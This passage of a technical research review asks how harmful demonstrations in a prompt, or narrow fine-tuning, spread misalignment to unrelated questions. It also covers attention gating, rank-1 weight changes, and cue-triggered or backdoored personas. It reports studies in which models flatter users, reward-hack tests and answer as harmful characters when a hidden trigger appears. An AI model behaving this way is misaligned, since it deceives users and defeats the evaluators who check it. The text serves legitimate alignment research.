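| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once the answers were labeled as mistakes or as someone else's. An attention head that matched only the layout would treat labeled and unlabeled pairs alike, so format gating based on layout alone can't explain the results. The meaning of the labels must have affected the model's answers.

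The request to continue also had no effect without harmful content. When it accompanied safe advice of matching length, the misalignment rate on the strictly unrelated questions stayed at 0%, compared with 54.3% when it accompanied harmful documents, for both finance and sports. Gemini also gave misaligned answers without any examples. In the finance version of another test, a prompt that only described a misaligned character produced a rate of 68.8%, about the same as harmful documents with a request to imitate them (66.4%). A general description can therefore have a similar effect to specific examples, as the summary account predicts, but this doesn't show that the model forms such a description by itself.

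Harmful answers had much less effect when Liu and colleagues put them in earlier assistant turns of a real chat history, as if the model had written them itself, than when they appeared as demonstrations inside a single message. On 35 new questions chosen to bring out bad traits, Gemini's misalignment rate was 4.8% after financial answers in earlier turns and 1.0% after sports answers. Demonstrations inside a single message produced rates of 53% to 68% on the same questions, depending on the template and subject. This is the most surprising result because, if a model infers its character from the text, its own past answers should be the best evidence.

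One possible reason is that a series with a blank at the end looks like a text to complete, while an ordinary conversation gives the model no particular reason to repeat itself. This fits the conflict account better than a simple inference about the speaker. It also limits how widely the results apply in practice, because the prompts with the strongest effects are unlike most conversations.

A request to preserve the earlier style and attitude changed the results, and the two models that Liu and colleagues compared responded to it differently. The researchers also presented the harmful answers as the output of a software tool.

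| Model and subject | Assistant's own turns | With request to continue | Tool output | With request to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the pattern wherever it came from, while Grok followed it mainly in its own turns. The role attached to a text can therefore limit the text's influence in one model and not in another. The Grok difference was large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The judge also missed some misalignment in these conditions. Of 11 Gemini answers that followed a request to continue, a human rater labeled all 11 misaligned and the judge labeled only two.

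### Fewer examples, and retrieved ones

If unrelated demonstrations affect answers only because their number makes up for their low relevance, using fewer of them should remove most of the effect. Liu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, drawing them all from one set of examples. The rates below exclude incoherent answers.

| Demonstrations | Financial advice | False beliefs |
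|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

The misalignment rate was no lower with two financial examples than with eight. Yet cutting eight examples to two would reduce their share of attention from 80% to 50%, assuming about 100 tokens per example and the scores from the earlier worked example. The result is also some evidence against the claim that prompts have narrow effects because they contain few examples, since two were enough to produce misalignment in this model.

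The decline in longer prompts is harder to interpret. Gemini refused more often as the reckless advice accumulated, perhaps because a long series makes it more obvious how bad the advice is. The test used only one set of examples, so the decline could also come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt. By contrast, Afonin and colleagues found that misalignment in Gemini 3 Pro kept rising up to 32 examples when the examples were false statements.

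Harmful text can also reach a prompt through a search program. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each question. When the documents were presented as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of on-topic financial questions and 2.6% of sports questions. The rates were 18.8% and 54.5% when the documents were presented as behavior to follow.

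On the general questions, the financial documents produced a misalignment rate of 4.5% even when the prompt presented them as behavior to follow, and the increase was not statistically significant. The drop from 18.8% to 4.5% may partly reflect a difference in measurement rather than topical distance. The first figure counts unsafe advice, while the second counts misaligned answers among coherent ones, and the coherence rule excluded 102 of 256 answers. With those answers included, 12.9% scored as unsafe. For sports, the general rate was 50%, close to the on-topic rate, but it is based on just 22 answers.

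### Models that show no effect

The demonstrations' effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations, 12.5% after false beliefs and 0% after documents. For Kimi K2.5, Liu and colleagues found a rate of 6.2% after false beliefs and almost no effect from financial demonstrations. The null results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 came from a screen with only 32 outputs per condition, which could miss a weak effect. A model with a true rate of 5% would produce no misaligned answers in 32 about one time in five.

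A model may show no misalignment because its attention filters out the examples, or because it detects their pattern and refuses to follow it. The refusals that Liu and colleagues saw in open Qwen and Mistral models suggest the second explanation. A model that refuses a harmless question because of earlier financial examples has not filtered those examples out. The published rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude are consistent with either explanation.

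### Characters built from harmless facts

Harmless examples can also change answers to unrelated questions. In a February 2026 post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B first-person facts from Hitler's life, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, none of which identified him on its own. At around six facts, the model switched sharply to answering as Hitler, following the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues had proposed. Its average alignment score on 38 questions about daily life, ethics, AI and other subjects fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

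The researchers then showed that formatting unrelated to the question's subject could control the effect. They mixed the Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary statements by an AI assistant and put special tags around only the Hitler facts. The model answered as Hitler almost every time when the test question had tags, and stayed closer to its usual character when it did not. When the researchers moved the tags to the assistant's statements, the pattern reversed. Attention heads that match tags could produce this result, and so could a model that infers a separate character for each format.

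Up to 90 examples from data sets about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, taken from earlier work on fine-tuning, caused essentially no change in the model's character. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can call up a character only if it is already well represented in the training text. If so, the limit depends on what the model has learned and not on how closely the examples' topic relates to the question.

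They also regard much of the effect as role-play, because the models often seem to infer that the user wants them to adopt a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for signs of role-play inside the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

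Biographical facts in the prompt made models speak as historical figures but changed little in what the probe measured. Fine-tuning Llama on bad medical advice shifted the probe's scores for false statements about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28 toward "true," a much broader internal change than role-play caused. Fine-tuning alone was not enough to cause such a change, since training on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure shifted the scores for that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues did not put bad advice in the prompt, so it is still unclear whether misalignment from demonstrations would also have little effect on the probe's scores.

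### Some evidence that changing the subject matters

Some of the evidence is consistent with topical gating. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether refusing, flattering the user or stating falsehoods in one conversation turn makes the same behavior more likely in the next. They added the probability that a behavior continues once it has occurred to the probability that it stays absent once it is absent. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. When the questions in a conversation were closely related, the sum averaged 1.31 across three open models and was nearly 1.6 for refusal.

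This carryover weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that each turn changed the subject, as relevance gating predicts. But sorting questions by similarity also groups together those that a model would refuse anyway, so part of the carryover could come from the questions themselves and disappear when they are shuffled. Simhi and colleagues measured behavior and internal states in these conversations, and neither shows directly what the attention heads attended to.

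### What attention could still be doing

Gemini 3.1 Pro's misalignment rate on strictly unrelated questions was 28.6%, so the strong, topical form of relevance gating does not hold for this model. Attention must have carried something usable from the financial advice into those answers. Either some heads attended to the advice despite the change of subject, or a small amount of attention was enough. In both cases, the information carried over was not specific to money.

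Attention could still act as a gate for format, role or instructions, but the experiment with chat histories limits where that gate could operate. The request to continue came in the final message, after the harmful answers. No position can attend to later text, so the keys and values of the harmful answers were the same with and without the request. The rise from 4.8% to 52.4% in Gemini must therefore have come from computation at later positions.

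The request could have changed the query vectors so that heads attended more to the harmful answers. Attention would then be gating the examples' influence according to the instruction, largely regardless of topic. Or the heads could have read much the same information regardless of the request, and later layers used it only when the request called for it. Attention weights alone would probably look very different under these two explanations, but neither Afonin and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured them. No published study appears to have measured both attention to the demonstrations and emergent misalignment in the same experiment.

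Liu and colleagues examined activations in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They found a direction that distinguished harmful text with a request to continue from the other combinations of content and framing. Though derived from finance, the direction also worked for sports. But steering the model against it lowered misalignment only from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, no more than random directions did, so the direction is correlated with the behavior but has not been shown to cause it.

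## Whether changed weights affect every question

The fourth premise of relevance gating, that a change to the weights is part of every forward pass, is true by construction, but how much the change affects a given answer depends on the vector it acts on.

### The algebra of a weight change

Suppose training adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix $W$. For an input vector $x$, the matrix now produces

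$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x.$$

The simplest change has rank 1, so two vectors $a$ and $b$ are enough to write it as $\Delta W = b\,a^\top$. Then

$$(W + b\,a^\top)x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

The change adds the vector $b$ multiplied by the number $a \cdot x$. This number is large when $x$ points along $a$ and zero when the two are at right angles. If it is negative, the change subtracts a multiple of $b$. A higher-rank adapter sums several terms of this kind.

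Suppose a question about savings gives $a \cdot x = 2$ and a question about boredom gives $a \cdot x = 0.1$. The change adds $2b$ to the first output and $0.1b$ to the second. The model uses the changed matrix both times, but the effect on the boredom question is a twentieth as large and might not change the answer.

Whether a change behaves like this depends on what $a$ responds to. Inputs from different questions share a common part $m$, since every chat prompt contains the same markers and requires a reply. If $t$ is the part that depends on the topic, then $x = m + t$ and $a \cdot x = a \cdot m + a \cdot t$. Two rank-1 changes could therefore look the same on financial questions but differ on others, for example if one acts mainly through $a \cdot m$ and the other through $a \cdot t$.

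| What $a$ mainly responds to | $a \cdot m$ | $a \cdot t$, savings | $a \cdot t$, boredom | Added for savings | Added for boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.05 | $2b$ | $0.1b$ |
| The common part | 1.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | $2b$ | $1.8b$ |

Financial examples alone cannot distinguish these changes, because both add $2b$ to the savings question. The second change acts almost like a constant, as the fourth premise requires.

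Even a constant addition won't affect the answers to every question equally. Suppose it raises the score of a reckless answer by 2 points relative to the alternatives. If the model would have given that answer half the time, the probability rises to 88%. If the probability started at 0.1%, it rises only to about 0.7%, which a test with 50 answers per question would probably miss.

### A prompt as a recomputed weight change

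In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a given query, demonstrations have exactly the same effect as a rank-1 change to the first matrix of the feed-forward network. In the formula given earlier, $a = x / \lVert x \rVert^2$ and $b = W(x' - x)$, where $x$ is the output of attention without the demonstrations and $x'$ is the output with them. This is the smallest change with this effect. A complete transformer block also needs a correction vector added to its output.

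The model in effect recomputes this change for each query, whereas training fixes its change in advance. A small example shows why this matters. Let $W$ leave its input unchanged, and let the savings question give $x = (2, 0)$, which the demonstrations turn into $x' = (2, 3)$. The equivalent change is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the boredom question gives $x = (1, 2)$ and attention ignores the demonstrations. Then $x' = x$, and the recomputed change is zero. If a developer had instead stored the savings change in the weights, it would add $(0, 1.5)$ for the boredom question, half of what it adds for the savings question. A fixed change affects any input that overlaps with the ones it was made for.

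Dherin and colleagues also tried to replace the recomputed changes with a single fixed one. They fitted it to between 1 and 100 queries, using a one-layer transformer trained on simple numerical prediction. With more queries, the fixed change came closer to reproducing the prompt's effect on new queries. But the new queries were of the same kind, so the experiment didn't test how a fixed change affects questions on a different subject.

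Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to current model designs. They removed a prompt from Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and recalculated the equivalent weight changes for every token. The altered models gave almost the same probabilities as the originals did with the prompt. Infinitely many other weight changes would have worked too, so the calculation describes the prompt's effect but not how the model produces it. The original proof also covers networks that process their context without attention, so it cannot show that attention limits a prompt's reach.

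Dherin and colleagues work through a simplified case in which the two methods are even more similar. Without the softmax function, a head would add $(k_j \cdot q)\,v_j$ for each demonstration token $j$, where $q$ is the query vector. This has the same form as $(a \cdot x)\,b$, with the key in place of $a$ and the value in place of $b$, so a matching score controls the effect in both cases. But softmax makes demonstrations share attention with the rest of the prompt, while a weight change has no such limit. Training also adjusts $a$ and $b$ until they reduce the loss, whereas fixed matrices compute the keys and values from the prompt's text.

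### Traces on unrelated text

If a fine-tuned change acts on every input, it should be detectable on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Six of the models had become misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the samples.

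The averages showed the subject of the training. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, a technique that translates activations into words produced "stocks," "investments" and "high." When the researchers added an enlarged copy of the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

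Minder and colleagues measured how informative the traces were by giving them to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had learned. With the traces and five test prompts, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the traces did so for 39%, although it could use 50 test prompts.

This is good evidence that narrow training changes how a model processes unrelated text. It is weaker evidence about behavior, because the researchers enlarged the difference as far as they could while keeping the output coherent. The first few tokens are also a special case because they give little indication of a text's topic, so even a topic-dependent change might be active there. Later positions generally carried less information about the training, but still carried some.

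Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took three models trained on false facts and replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. All three became worse at predicting their training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

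The traces weakened considerably when the researchers added one ordinary web text for every ten training documents. When the two were mixed equally, the agents could no longer reliably identify the training. Broad training on chat left little or no trace. A constant effect on every input is therefore typical of training on narrow, uniform data, but not every weight change has to produce one.

An internal change may also fail to predict when behavior changes. Rao and colleagues followed the direction of a rank-1 adapter while training a model on risky financial advice. The direction turned sharply around step 200, as Turner and colleagues had reported in similar experiments. But the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when Rao and colleagues trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again.

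### A constant vector or a gate

Wang and colleagues' finding that adapters often add a nearly constant vector more directly supports the fourth premise. They placed rank-64 adapters only in the feed-forward networks of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In one task, the model learned to pick the riskier of two options, although nothing in the data labeled either option as risky or safe. It then described itself as a risk-taker.

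The researchers recorded the vector the adapter added at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Although the adapter's rank allowed 64 independent directions, in most tasks nearly all 40 vectors lay along a single line, with cosines close to 1 or −1.

That doesn't show the addition was constant. A rank-1 change always adds some multiple of $b$, so its outputs lie along one line even if it is 20 times stronger for a question about savings than for one about boredom. Cosines don't measure this difference in size.

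Replacing the adapter with a constant vector is a better test. Wang and colleagues did this in a task where the model had to infer the function $3x + 2$ from examples and then describe it. Constant vectors extracted from the adapters worked about as well as the adapters in early layers, but they generalized less well and their results varied more. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on this task, the risk task and one about locations. In the function and location tasks, however, the researchers added these vectors only at the code name of the function or city, which already makes the effect depend on the input.

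A constant vector can also produce conditional behavior. In another task, the model had to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Wang and colleagues trained one vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, though it usually didn't report having a trigger. When the researchers restored the original query vectors at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The added vector had apparently changed the queries so that the attention heads attended to the trigger when it was present.

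Weight changes and selective attention can jointly explain a model's answer. Training can change the weights in a way that stays fixed across prompts, while the effect of that change on a particular answer still depends on which parts of the prompt the model attends to.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

Fine-tuned misalignment can likewise depend on cues in the prompt. Earlier work had shown that models fine-tuned on insecure code behave worse in coding contexts, but Dubiński and colleagues found a much sharper difference between contexts when they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in the training data. They asked each model the usual general questions with no system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) and again with one that requested the answer as a Python string.

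| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only a tenth of the data was ordinary chat, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers without the cue. The chat examples favored a small $a \cdot x$ when nothing in the prompt suggested code, while the insecure examples still required a large one when something did. The original data set contained only code, so it lacked this contrast.

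The subject of a question can also serve as the cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When a question asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. These rates are low, but they follow the pattern that relevance gating predicts for prompts, even though the model had no examples in its prompt.

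Other cues have little to do with subject or meaning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it Hitler's personality when a question had a particular format, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training prompt. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of the time after training without the instruction. With the instruction as the system prompt, they did so almost every time. They also did so fairly often when the system prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters," which means the opposite but uses similar words.

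Further training can weaken this kind of hidden behavior. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, training it on 10,000 examples of helpful chat reduced its misalignment to nearly zero without the coding cue and to 0.41% with it.

Rao and colleagues found that surface features can also make such repairs look more complete than they are. They alternated between risky and safe financial advice, and about 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment. The model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But this apparent robustness came largely from the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice misaligned the model again.

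### What every prompt has in common

A learned behavior can stay narrow if it depends on particular cues. To spread, it has to depend on something that many prompts share, and an obvious candidate is the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which every chat prompt contains. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that a model has a default character, which it shows when it has no system prompt and which also influences how it behaves in other roles. Training should then spread widely if it changes the default character, but not if it changes only a particular role.

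To test this, they taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four behaviors, each under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones (reward hacking). For flattery, the training examples praised users who had proposed correct solutions, and the test measured how often the model confirmed incorrect ones. They defined the narrowness of a learned behavior as

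$$\text{narrowness} = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \text{average } B_{\text{other prompts}},$$

where $B$ is how strongly the model shows the behavior under a given system prompt. A model that hacks 74% of the time under its training prompt and 11% under the others has a narrowness of 63 points. A score near zero means that the behavior is as common elsewhere as where the model learned it.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. The further the state had moved, the narrower the learned behavior tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

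They then tested which token positions the behavior depended on. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced the activations at certain tokens with those of the original model and measured how much the behavior weakened. Replacing activations at the system prompt had a larger effect when the behavior was narrow, while the tokens that open the assistant's turn mattered more when it was broad. This fits the idea that broad behaviors depend on features common to all prompts, but it is a correlation across models and doesn't show that those tokens cause the behavior to spread.

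Zhao and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing the distance directly. They first used ordinary web text to train Qwen to respond under a "playful mentor" system prompt as it would under some other prompt. They then taught the model each behavior under the mentor prompt.

| Character imitated in the first stage | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, flattery | Narrowness, reward hacking |
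|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |

After the model had learned to respond as its default character, reward hacking spread completely and flattery spread much further than before, but the model still mentioned goblins mostly under the mentor prompt. The first stage of training may also have had separate effects. In a control with two unrelated characters, the distance barely changed, but narrowness fell to 16.9 for flattery and rose to 26.0 for reward hacking.

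Training can also confine a behavior to an ordinary system prompt. When Qwen learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant," it hacked 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty for changes to the answers the model gives without a system prompt. This time it hacked 74.2% of the time under the training prompt and 10.7% on average under the others.

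All of these tests varied the system prompt but kept the same type of question. They show that the reach of a weight change depends on context, but they don't measure how it varies as questions get further from the training topic.

### When training reaches fewer questions than a prompt

For some kinds of learning, training affects a model's answers to fewer questions than a prompt does. Lampinen and Chaudhry tested this with facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have known. One data set, from earlier research, had 3,600 one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time.'" For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the model the description and scored the correct name against three others.

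The model was almost always right when its prompt contained the entire data set. After fine-tuning on the same data, its accuracy was close to zero, compared with about 25% for guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had followed a description in training, regardless of the new description. So the changed weights strongly affected its answers without making the relevant fact available.

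The researchers also built an artificial body of knowledge with 110 categories and replaced its words with invented ones so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge. The training set had 2,200 short documents. Some tests required the model to reverse a statement, such as inferring "abmes include gruds" from "gruds are a type of abmes." Others required it to combine two facts. Putting documents in the prompt gave better results than fine-tuning on both kinds of test, even though the prompt held only an eighth of the documents for the largest data sets. The advantage was very small when the documents stated only which larger category something belonged to.

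There were exceptions. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals within this larger body of knowledge, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. A smaller Gemini model did worse with context than with fine-tuning on some tests. When Lampinen and Chaudhry replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with context fell considerably.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that a trained model usually applies what it has learned only when the current task cues it, directly or by association. They trained transformers from scratch on codebooks, each of which paired 40 input symbols with output symbols. The models saw every pair in each codebook's definition, but for some codebooks the researchers left certain pairs out of the encoding exercises. After training, the models could recite the definitions. They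 could also encode the omitted symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but failed almost completely when it was not.

When the researchers placed the relevant definition in the prompt among several irrelevant documents, the models could encode the missing symbols. Irrelevant documents alone did not help substantially. Selective attention should produce this result, but the models had to learn the skill from training examples in which earlier text helped with later text. Without such examples, they got only about 6% of these encodings right.

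Related training can partly close the gap. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained models on the source code of short programs and later asked for the programs' outputs. Learning to predict the code did not by itself teach a model to run it. When the training also included worked examples of other programs, one program's code could teach a model as much as up to 100 examples of its use. The models still followed instructions from training less reliably than instructions in the prompt.

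### How the same fact can be flexible in a prompt and rigid in the weights

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues use the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" to illustrate the problem. If this sentence is in the prompt and the question is "Who taught Aristotle?", an attention head can match the two occurrences of "Aristotle." The first occurrence already carries information about Plato from the preceding words, and the head can pass this on to the answer. If the question is "Who did Plato teach?", an induction head can match "Plato" and read what came after it. The model doesn't need to prepare for either question in advance, because it finds the match once the question is in the prompt. A question about boredom matches neither name, so the sentence should receive little attention.

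Training on the same sentence rewards the model for predicting "Aristotle" after "Plato taught." In the simplest case, $a$ responds to "Plato taught" and $b$ raises the score of "Aristotle." The question "Who taught Aristotle?" then gives a small $a \cdot x$, and even a large one would raise the score of "Aristotle" when the answer is "Plato." Real models store facts in more complicated ways, but this case shows how a changed matrix can be used in every computation without helping the model answer a reversed question.

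The same algebra suggests why a trait can spread further than a fact. The same $b$ can make many different reckless answers more likely, and a single $a$ works for all of them if it responds to something every prompt contains. Unrelated facts each need a different answer, so no constant vector can supply them all.
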